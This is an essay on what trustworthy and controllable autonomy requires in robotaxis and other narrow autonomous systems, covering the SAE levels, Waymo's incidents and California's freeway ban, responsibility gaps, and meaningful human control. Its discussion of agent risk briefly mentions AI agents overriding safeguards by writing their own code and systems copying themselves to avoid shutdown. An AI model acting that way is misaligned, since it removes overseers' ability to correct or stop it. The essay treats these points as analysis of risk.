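# What trustworthy and controllable autonomy requires in vehicles and other narrow autonomous systems

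## What are narrow autonomous systems, and what is asked of them?

A narrow autonomous system is a machine that acts without moment-to-moment human direction within one limited kind of task. Examples include driverless metro trains and drones that fly a survey route on their own. The robotaxi, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, has the richest public record of any example. Its hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, do the whole driving task, and no person needs to watch the road.

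A passenger in San Francisco enters a destination in the app of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A car with an empty driver's seat picks her up and takes her about four miles across town. On the way, the software makes every second-to-second decision a driver would make, without anyone approving it first. It decides which lane to take, how fast to go, whether the man at the kerb is about to step out, and how long to wait behind a double-parked van.

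People made many other choices before she got in. Waymo's staff drew the boundary of the service area. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company expanded its service areas by that amount across five markets in October 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company expands in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. California licensed the service and can narrow the licence. Since 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, so her route keeps to surface streets even when a freeway would be faster. The passenger, not the car, decided where to go and whether the trip was worth making.

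Several people can still intervene while the car is driving itself. The passenger can ask it to pull over. A police officer can wave it down if the software recognises the gesture. Waymo's remote staff can help a car that is stuck. This happened about four times for every hundred rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting the empty driving between rides, according to state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

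Trips like hers are now routine in some cities. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It operates in 15 US cities and says it provides more than half a million rides a week. The other large fleets are Chinese. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its quarterly results (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July (Huxiu, *小马智行*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), though that number seems to include places where it is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Tesla had registered 319 of its Cybercabs in Texas by 8 October (Huxiu, *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够*, 2026), though not all of them are necessarily in service.

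### Autonomy, breadth and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's essay about artificial general intelligence, distinguishes autonomy from generality and intelligence. It uses autonomy to mean independence of action, generality to mean breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence to mean competence at cognitive tasks. A machine can have a great deal of one and very little of the others. A chess program can outplay any human, but it does nothing until somebody starts a game. A thermostat has very little intelligence, yet it runs a heating system all winter without instruction.

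A general system can do many unlike kinds of task well, including tasks its makers never prepared it for. A robotaxi is highly autonomous, since it drives itself for hours in heavy traffic, but it is far from general. It cannot book a restaurant, and it may be unable to serve a suburb five miles outside its service area. Aguirre calls such systems "autonomous but limited in scope".

When a machine has one job, people can write down what doing it properly involves, where the machine may do it, and what should happen when it fails. It is hard even to begin such a list for a general system. Driving is somewhat harder to specify than other narrow tasks because a city street will sooner or later contain almost anything, including floods, parades, a mattress, or a police officer with a flashlight. A good share of robotaxis' trouble comes from this mismatch between a narrow task and its varied surroundings.

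Some specialists dislike the word "autonomous". SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions most of the industry uses, lists both it and "self-driving" as deprecated terms. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving", because so many people work behind the scenes. That is a fair complaint about how companies sell the product, but remote staff who help occasionally do not direct the car from moment to moment, so it is still autonomous in the limited sense that matters here.

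### The SAE levels

Road vehicles are usually sorted by the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who is the fallback. The fallback is whoever has to take over the driving, or bring the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or meets conditions it wasn't designed for.

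| Level | SAE's name | Who must watch the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver, while the system does both | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person who must be ready to respond |
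| 4 | High driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

In ordinary usage, "driver assistance" is extended to cover both level 1 and level 2, since both require a human to supervise the whole time. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for levels 3 to 5. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are level 4.

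At level 3, the system does all the driving, so the person in the seat may look away, but she has to stay available to take over. An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) gave the reason: driving and responding safely when the system can't continue are distinct abilities, and a machine may have one without the other. A level 3 system that meets something it cannot handle issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, after which the human has to act. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, she also has to notice certain failures of the vehicle and decide whether and how to bring it to a safe stop. At level 4, the system must reach safety without her help. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 confused enough people that SAE and the International Organization for Standardization made it a main subject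 of their 2021 revision, which also added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, from the website of the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, gives a plainer version. It describes trips by what the person in the car must do. On some trips she will need to drive, if prompted, "in order to maintain safety", and on others only to reach her destination. This is roughly the difference between levels 3 and 4, since sleeping through the prompt puts her in danger on the first kind of trip but only makes her late on the second. Smith also separates trips on which a person doesn't need to drive but may from trips on which she isn't allowed to. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry explainer, treats a ban on driver intervention as part of level 4. Smith's version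 is more useful because whether a person needs to take over and whether the design lets her do so are separate matters.

A level on the SAE scale applies to whichever feature is engaged, though people often misread the scale as a ranking of cars or of quality. One car may be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the car park ten minutes later. The level also describes the roles that the design gives the person and the system, regardless of what either actually does. In SAE's account, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds her speed is still the driver, but is negligent. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it steps in only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. SAE meant its definitions to describe systems, not to set requirements for them, so a level 4 label is no evidence that the car drives well.

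### Operating domain and minimal risk condition

Every system below level 5 is designed to work only in certain conditions, including particular roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions its operating domain (in the standards, the "operational design domain"). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation gives the example of a level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on limited-access divided highways. If the traffic clears, the highway is about to end, or a snowstorm sets in, the car is leaving its domain, and the system alerts the driver to resume driving.

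Some of these limits are much easier to stay within than others. The edge of a highway network is fixed, so programmers can put it on a map. But a snowstorm can start during a trip, and a new row of traffic cones may appear. The system has to detect these changes itself, using the same sensors and software that the changes may make less reliable.

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no driver to alert when it cannot continue, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition itself. This is a stable state, usually a safe stop. SAE's level 4 example is a complete power failure in the vehicle. The automated driving system must still bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which in practice requires some reserve power for steering and braking.

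How safe a stop is depends a good deal on where the car stops, and also on how many cars stop at once. Stopping on the shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a live lane. During a power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo vehicles stopped and paralysed traffic, Huxiu reported. Stopping may have been sensible for each car individually, but together the cars blocked streets that the city needed clear.

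### Reliability, safety and controllability

Those stranded cars were not doing their job, but a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. Reliability means doing the task consistently, safety means not causing harm, and controllability means that people can direct or stop the machine. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A robotaxi that never leaves the garage is very safe but completely unreliable. A driver assistance system that gives up control as soon as the driver asks is highly controllable, but it is unreliable if it fails to detect the lane markings every wet evening.

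Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes, Sataua reported. Waymo says the latest incidents involved no collisions or injuries. They were plainly failures of reliability, because staying out of closed lanes is part of the task and the cars did not do it consistently.

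The cars may still have been unsafe, because construction closures tend to have workers in them and an error that has hurt nobody so far can carry a serious risk. The DMV took that view when it called the cars' freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". "Safe" can refer to a record of past harm or to the chance of future harm, and a system may look good by one measure and worrying by the other.

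The DMV also cited an incident that has more to do with controllability. Highway Patrol officers in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold the traffic behind them, and a Waymo tried to get past. The car did not follow the officers' direction, but the DMV was able to take the whole fleet off California's freeways with an order. Whether a robotaxi is controllable therefore depends on who is trying to control it and how quickly they need it to respond.

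### Trustworthiness, trust and acceptance

A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated task in stated conditions. Trust is the attitude of the person relying on it, and people can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A driver who falls asleep while using a level 2 system trusts it far too much. Another person may refuse to board a robotaxi that drives better than they do.

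Reimer thinks the public currently trusts these cars too much. He told Sataua that people get into them expecting them to work perfectly, and that they should not. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the limits of their systems, including the human help they rely on, because people accept a technology more readily when they understand what it cannot do. This is one researcher's judgement and not an experimental result, but it describes the right goal, which is trust that matches what the system can do.

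Acceptance is different again, because it is a decision to use a system or to permit it, and people make that decision for many reasons. Someone late for a train may take a robotaxi that frightens her because it is the nearest car. Ridership is therefore a poor measure of trust. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, then rose to about 357,000 in September. He notes that the dip coincided with Waymo's pause in freeway service, which began to lift only at the end of July. The dip may therefore reflect the reduced service more than a loss of confidence after the construction-zone incidents in May.

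Passengers choose whether to ride in a robotaxi, but a cyclist who shares the lane with one never agreed to its presence. Whoever grants the permit decides for her whether to accept it.

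## Is autonomy harmful in itself?

People may object to driverless cars because they think it is bad for a machine to act without direction, whatever the results, or only because they think autonomy makes crashes and other bad results more likely. Suppose that a city's robotaxis and its human taxi drivers injure the same number of people, in the same sorts of crash. Someone who worries only about results should then have no preference between them, so anyone who still prefers the human drivers must think that autonomy is bad in itself, and needs to explain what is bad about it.

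### Does risk grow with the control people cede?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people increase as they hand more control to an AI agent. This is a claim about the consequences of autonomy. They define an AI agent as software that makes plans to suit its situation in an unpredictable environment, and many of their examples use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, a program displays what the model wrote, and people control everything else. At higher levels, the model chooses which software tools to use, and then, higher still, which steps to take and when to stop. They call only the top level, where the model writes and runs new code, "fully autonomous".

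Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The models inside these agents make mistakes, and they may respond differently to similar situations.
2. A person who checks every step can catch a mistake early. As she hands over more steps, mistakes feed into later steps, and actions that are harmless one by one may combine into something harmful.
3. People write safeguards for the behaviour they foresee. An agent that creates its own code can act outside the range those safeguards cover, and might override them.
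4. Harm therefore becomes likelier and harder to stop as autonomy rises, above all in an agent that writes its own code.
5. Full autonomy offers no clear benefit to set against this, so nobody should build such an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from companies, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, then considered how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy and safety. Their conclusion is a reasoned forecast, since they did not count failures at each level of autonomy. They also qualify it. They accept that some benefits, such as saving people time, can grow with autonomy, and they think semi-autonomous systems strike a better balance.

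Vehicles appear in their paper mainly as background. A robotaxi is not fully autonomous in their sense, because it works within the functions its engineers gave it and does not write new code for itself. It probably belongs at their fourth level, where people decide which functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. The step in their argument about agents escaping their safeguards by writing code therefore does not apply to driving.

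The step about mistakes feeding into later ones does apply to vehicles. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The philosopher Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, recounts what investigators first reported. The software detected her about six seconds before impact and classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact it determined that the car needed emergency braking, but it had no way to brake that hard. Uber's engineers had left out that ability because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically, and they had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. They relied on a safety driver, who did not prevent the crash.

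The argument's comparison is harder to apply to vehicles. Mitchell and colleagues compare an agent acting alone with an agent under human control, but on the road the alternative to the software is usually a human driver, who may be tired, drunk or looking at her phone. Replacing her with software removes her mistakes as well as her checks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often software and human drivers crash, which can't be deduced from the concept of autonomy.

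### Narrow machines and machines with their own goals

An agent that can write any code is alarming partly because it isn't confined to one job. Aguirre's account of AI risk centres on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he thinks pose the most acute dangers. Such a system could replace people outright, and he doubts that anyone could control it. Without generality, much of that danger goes away. A robotaxi that misjudges a junction can kill someone, but it can't respond to a shutdown order by copying itself onto another company's computers.

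Aguirre wants the law to follow the same pattern. He would place the heaviest liability on developers of systems that have all three properties and leave self-driving cars, which lack generality, under the considerable regulation they already face. He also proposes tiers of safety rules based on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. He defines strong intelligence as matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A robotaxi that drives as well as an expert would therefore have two strong properties, autonomy and intelligence, and need independent safety audits, while one that drives worse would have only strong autonomy. It is odd that better driving should bring stricter rules. The three properties are a poor guide to which cars are likely to hit somebody, though they may be a good guide to which machines could threaten a whole society.

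In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on AI that remains a tool, Aguirre says that being a tool only means a system isn't inherently unsafe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw has no intention of harming its owner, but it can still badly injure a careless one. He thinks systems with two of the three properties need major efforts to manage, and he wants developers to quantify the chance that an autonomous system exceeds its limits.

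Wheeler distinguishes machines that generate their own goals from machines to which people merely cede control in some area. He argues that a machine that was autonomous in the demanding sense would have to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise that plan in the light of experience. A robotaxi doesn't do this. The passenger supplies the destination and engineers supply the rest of its aims, so the fear of a machine that turns against people has little to do with robotaxis. Keep the Future Human describes an obedient autonomous agent as a concept in tension, because a system that acts for itself tends to follow its own priorities. There is less tension in a robotaxi, because its decisions are mostly about how to reach the destination the passenger chose.

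Wheeler thinks that merely ceding control is arguably the more pressing concern, which he presents as a dilemma. If a car needs a person's approval before it classifies an object or acts, it isn't really driving itself and people lose the benefit they wanted, but if it doesn't need approval, they inherit its mistakes.

Those mistakes may be strange. Driving software relies heavily on deep learning, in which a network of simple processing units learns from a very large number of examples. Wheeler worries that such networks sometimes categorize the world differently from people. He describes an experiment in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a few pixel-level changes to pictures of cars that a network had learned to recognize. The pictures looked the same to people, but the network now classed them as not showing cars. Engineers can add the altered pictures to the training examples,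 but Wheeler suspects that the weakness would then turn up somewhere else.

Those pictures show that a network can fail where no person would, so a scene that looks easy to a human driver may be hard for the car. But Szegedy's team made them deliberately, more than a decade ago, and they reveal little about how often a present-day robotaxi, with several kinds of sensor, misreads an ordinary street. The worry is also about reliability rather than autonomy, since the same network could make the same error in a car with a driver at the wheel. Autonomy makes the error more dangerous because it removes someone who might have caught it.

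Wheeler ends by suggesting a speculative remedy, machines that reflect on the consequences of their actions and form life-plans shaped by empathy for people. This looks unwise for a taxi, because it would risk giving the car goals that conflict with its passengers' in order to prevent errors such as misreading a bicycle.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, shows that there is a good deal between ceding control and keeping it, the two choices Wheeler's dilemma seems to offer. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose this separately from how capable the agent is and where it works. A mediocre agent with a simple, well-defined task can therefore have more autonomy than a brilliant one that has to consult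 its user before every action.

Their five levels are defined by the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An observer can watch the agent, but her only control is an emergency off-switch. A robotaxi passenger is close to an observer, although she picks the destination and can ask the car to pull over. The scheme works less well for people who aren't users, such as an officer directing traffic or a cyclist in the next lane, because the car's actions affect them but a user's off-switch doesn't help them.

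Designers of cars also have less freedom to require human approval than designers of office software. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres in a second, so nobody can approve each use of the brakes. But a person often has time to approve driving into a street where the car has detected cones and flashing lights. A company could give its cars complete autonomy over braking and very little over entering road works.

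Feng and colleagues point out that more human involvement can introduce errors when the information is too complex for the user to follow. They still think that, in most cases, the risks of agents that leave the user with only an off-switch may outweigh the benefits. Somebody decides how much autonomy a machine gets, which counts against the claim that nobody is responsible for what the machine then does.

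### If nobody is to blame

That claim is one of the strongest reasons to think autonomy is bad in itself. It concerns who can answer for a crash, so it applies even if robotaxis and human drivers injure the same number of people.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets these conditions. If a man burns his house down with a working candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this changes when machines alter their own rules while in use. He imagines a lift that adapts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because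 the lift had altered its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly responsible. He calls this a responsibility gap, and he doesn't think we can realistically avoid it by giving up such machines.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, nobody could justly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. But he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, since otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

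*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, takes Matthias and Sparrow to imply that nobody is responsible when a self-driving car hits someone. Sparrow's argument applies poorly to cars because it rests on what soldiers owe to people they set out to kill, and a robotaxi company does not set out to kill anyone. It also concerns machines that act on their own reasons. Sparrow concedes that "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target after launch, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. A robotaxi driving to an address is more like these weapons, at least in that people set the goal and the machine works out how to reach it.

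Much the same goes for another objection to autonomous weapons that Wheeler reports. Some critics hold that a machine can't understand the value of a life, so letting it end one is an affront to the victim's dignity. This objection is powerful against a machine that selects people to kill, but a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has not selected her.

Matthias's argument comes closer, since driving software does learn, but it matters when the learning happens. If a company trains its software, tests it and then installs a fixed version in every car, the cars don't change their own rules on the road, as the lift in his example does while in use. The company still can't predict every manoeuvre, but it can find out roughly how often the software fails and in which conditions, and it can keep the cars off the road until it has fixed a fault. That seems like enough control to make the company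 responsible. A restaurant that knows its fridge breaks down about once a month is to blame for the resulting food poisoning, even if it couldn't predict the day. Matthias himself allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

Picking out an individual is harder. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on criminal law, ties a programmer's responsibility to risks that she could foresee and that fell within her job. She might be responsible for a badly designed algorithm, but not for a pedestrian unforeseeably slipping and falling into the road. The chapter also reports that after the crash in Tempe, the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television at the time. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had the least say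 over how the car worked, and dropped the criminal investigation of Uber. When a robotaxi crashes with no one in the driver's seat, prosecutors have no safety driver to charge.

The law can still name a responsible party. Aguirre argues that because AI systems cannot be held responsible, people and organisations must be. A legislature could, for instance, impose strict liability, which would make the operating company pay for any harm its cars cause, whether or not anybody proves it was at fault. Aguirre would reserve strict liability for the most dangerous general systems, partly because fault is so hard to trace in complex AI. That reason seems to apply to driving software too, so his proposal may be too lenient on car companies.

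Some philosophers think that rules and agreements can create moral responsibility as well as legal liability. A project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government defends this view against Sparrow. For example, driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but once the law requires everyone to keep right, a driver who chooses the left wrongs the people she endangers. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The head of safety at a robotaxi company might take the job on such terms.

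These arrangements settle who pays and who has to answer questions, but it is less clear that they settle who deserves blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish culpability from accountability and from getting people to take responsibility beforehand. A company might compensate a dead pedestrian's family in full and still be unable to tell them why the car didn't stop. Or it might explain the failure fully and show that everyone had taken reasonable care. The head of safety would then have agreed to take the blame for something that wasn't her fault. Whether her agreement can make her blameworthy, or only oblige her to apologise and resign, is a moral question that liability law does not settle.

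People already live with some deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack. But a large robotaxi company can expect a certain number of deaths each year and keep operating, so it has a strong duty to investigate crashes and explain them. If it neglects that duty, the wrong is the company's conduct, which autonomy made possible but not inevitable.

### Giving up the wheel

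Autonomy might also be bad in itself because it takes away something worth doing. Feng and colleagues note that some tasks have intrinsic value for the people who do them, even when an agent could take over, and that people build skills by doing things themselves. Driving is such a task for some people, and someone who drives a mountain road on a Sunday for pleasure would gain nothing from a machine that drove it for her.

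A taxi passenger is in a different position, since she wasn't going to drive anyway. The taxi driver is the one who stops driving, and he mainly loses his income. That is a serious harm, and Mitchell and colleagues count job losses among the risks of AI agents, but it results from automation and a government could soften it. A blind passenger may even gain independence, because she can leave when she likes without relying on a relative for a lift. Giving up control over a vehicle sometimes increases a person's control over their own life.

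The loss would be more troubling if people had no choice about it, for instance if a city banned human drivers or insurers made driving too expensive for them. Designers need not assume that driving will end up this way. In his MIT thesis, Stayton questions the common assumption that complete autonomy is the most valuable future for cars. He finds that existing and planned systems mix human and machine work far more than people usually recognise, so what part people should play remains an open question.

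People outside the car may also lose something when it drives itself. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Brooks describes the streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where pedestrians and drivers constantly interact. He asks how people will feel about sharing that space with cars that can't take part. The question is fair, but he doesn't show that people would mind much. Software that recognises a pedestrian's wave and stops for her meets her practical need but can't return the courtesy. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with a physical injury.

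### When ceding control does harm

Lifts operate all day without human direction, and hardly anyone objects. Matthias's lift makes mistakes, but the mistake he describes only makes a man miss a meeting. The same rate of mistakes would be intolerable in a car outside a school. It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. A robotaxi can correct a wrong turn, and the company can refund the fare, but nobody can reverse a death.

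People accept high stakes when failure is rare enough. They ride in lifts, where a brake failure could kill them, because the brakes almost never fail. An unreliable machine needs someone with the ability and time to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people checked the warning against other systems and found the error before anyone launched anything.

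The Uber car in Tempe left almost no time for human correction. Its software determined that it had to brake hard only about a second before it hit the woman. Human correction in traffic therefore often comes too late for the first victim, but it can still protect others if somebody notices the fault and has the power to keep the cars parked until engineers have fixed it.

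## What does it mean to control a vehicle that nobody is driving?

The managers who can keep a faulty fleet parked have a great deal of control over the cars without touching a steering wheel, while someone holding the wheel may have surprisingly little. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) imagine a woman called Lucy driving home through thick fog, steering the car herself. She can't see that a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car follows her steering exactly, so it will hit the wreck unless something intervenes, even though all she wants is to get home safely.

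In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla drove into a lorry crossing its path. The driver was using Autopilot, a level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped. He had all the usual means of controlling a car, and the car still did something he didn't want.

Holding the wheel isn't necessary for control either, but getting where you planned to go isn't enough. A bus passenger does that without choosing the speed or the route, and we would hardly say she controls the bus. The psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). If a person controls a vehicle whenever it responds to her at any of these levels, a robotaxi passenger controls the car simply because it goes to her address. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find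 this definition too loose, because the passenger may not understand how her plan turns into movement, and because software could also count as being in control, although nobody can hold it responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

A more demanding idea of control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In the mid-2010s the campaign group Article 36 argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers couldn't design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

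They denied that having a person "in the loop" is enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information to do anything else. They also denied that someone must approve each attack just before it happens, as some critics of autonomous weapons wanted. They thought a commander could control a weapon from far away and in advance if she really understood what it would do, but they doubted that existing military procedures ensured this. A robotaxi company might control its cars in the same way.

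The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and can respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside, agree that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her behaviour doesn't respond to a reason she accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this account by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

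They call one condition tracking. The system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the result. It must also respond to the relevant facts, since a rule about braking for children achieves nothing if the sensors miss the child. It has to do this across a range of situations, including ones that haven't happened yet. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car can likewise behave well for the wrong reason, and its record on familiar streets may not reveal this.

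The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. She need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving.

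An organisation can easily split these two kinds of understanding between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent accidents as well as help allocate blame, because someone who knows about a fault and knows she will have to answer for it has good reason to fix it.

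### From immediate intentions to general plans

A vehicle can't respond to everybody's reasons at once, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order them by how closely they bear on what it does. An intention to brake or steer right is closest. A plan to drive home is further away, and a society's norms and values, which affect the vehicle partly through traffic law, are further still. Distant reasons tend to be more complex and to work through nearer ones, as when a plan to get home is carried out in a long series of turns. Only the relative distance matters, so someone on Earth who steers a Mars rover away from a crater is acting on an immediate intention, even if the rover turns 14 minutes later.

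This ordering is most useful for cars that people and software take turns driving. The driver in the 2016 crash wanted to let go of the controls, and the Tesla responded to that immediate intention. But it failed to respond to his more general plan to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it did not detect that he was in no state to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. That would have taken more automation, so they conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, though this holds only if the added automation works.

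They also sketch a policy with two rules. The car responds to a nearer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass this test it follows the nearest. Under this policy Lucy's car lets her drive by hand until she is about to hit the wreck, then swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to go straight on.

A second driver, John, comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. The legal duty to rescue takes priority over his plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating such cars, and that a different policy could put the driver's freedom first.

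John's car is under human control in their sense, but the humans who control it are mostly legislators and engineers, and John might reasonably feel that he has lost control of it. He also cannot correct the car if it has mistaken a parked van for an accident. So it is not very informative to call a vehicle controlled without naming who controls it. This is harder to overlook with a robotaxi, because the passenger never drove it.

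### A robotaxi behind a cyclist

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist riding at 10 miles an hour on a narrow two-way street. Local law forbids drivers to cross the solid center line, even to pass a cyclist, but the car can't pass her at a safe distance without crossing it. If the car waits, it may be behind her for half a mile, which takes three minutes at her speed and just over one at 25 miles an hour.

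Several parties have reasons that bear on this choice. The cyclist doesn't want the car to hit her or follow close behind her. Any oncoming driver wants their lane to stay clear. The passenger wants to be on time, though presumably not if that would cause an injury. The legislature has forbidden crossing, perhaps because drivers on that stretch can't see far enough ahead. The company wants short trips because it then earns more per car, but this commercial reason has little moral weight.

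To meet the tracking condition, the car must behave differently when the relevant facts differ. It should drop back if the cyclist wobbles, and it should never pull out before a blind bend. A car that waits only because its software has misclassified the cyclist as a slow moped has done the right thing by luck, and it may follow her too closely. The car doesn't have to understand why a cyclist's life matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that tracking is a requirement on the whole system, including its engineers and the road, so people can build the response to a reason into the design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include changes to the street as part of that design. They suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't mix safely with cyclists, so the robotaxi wouldn't face this choice.

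It is less clear what the car should do when the oncoming lane is visibly empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that an automated driving system must always comply with all traffic rules, and sometimes with unwritten conventions too, so a car that followed their rule would wait. Suryana (2026) reaches a more flexible answer in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation. Suryana asked 18 experts on automated vehicles what reasons should guide a car's manoeuvres, sorted their answers into 13 categories, and used the example of overtaking a cyclist to work out an order of priority. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. The law and the safety of traffic as a whole are important but conditional, and other values count only when safety doesn't suffer.

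Under this ordering, the car could cross the line if obeying the law would put the cyclist in more danger, for instance because impatient drivers behind had started to squeeze past them both. It could not cross just to save the passenger two minutes. That seems a better rule than strict obedience, but it requires more of the software, which must correctly determine that crossing is safer. If it is wrong, the car may meet oncoming traffic head-on. A company that doubts its software can make this decision reliably should make the car wait.

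If the car crosses the line and forces an oncoming motorcyclist off the road, the passenger can't answer for it, because she chose only the destination and doesn't know how the software judges gaps. The manager who approved the manoeuvre could answer for it if she had seen how often the software misjudged gaps in testing and accepted that people would hold her to account. But perhaps an engineer knew that the software underestimated the speed of motorcycles and thought the release was the manager's responsibility, while the manager had never heard of the problem. Then the company has split the two kinds of understanding between two people, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, and the motorcyclist may find nobody who can properly answer to him.

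Suryana describes tracing more strictly, as requiring at least one person in the vehicle's control loop who can intervene. A robotaxi fails that standard whenever nobody can step in, however well its designers understood it. The original version suits driverless vehicles better, since the manager could have prevented the crash months earlier by refusing to approve the manoeuvre. The stricter version covers the moments after the car has pulled out, when her foresight can no longer protect the motorcyclist and only someone who can intervene in time, such as remote staff, could help.

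### Turning the theory into design requirements

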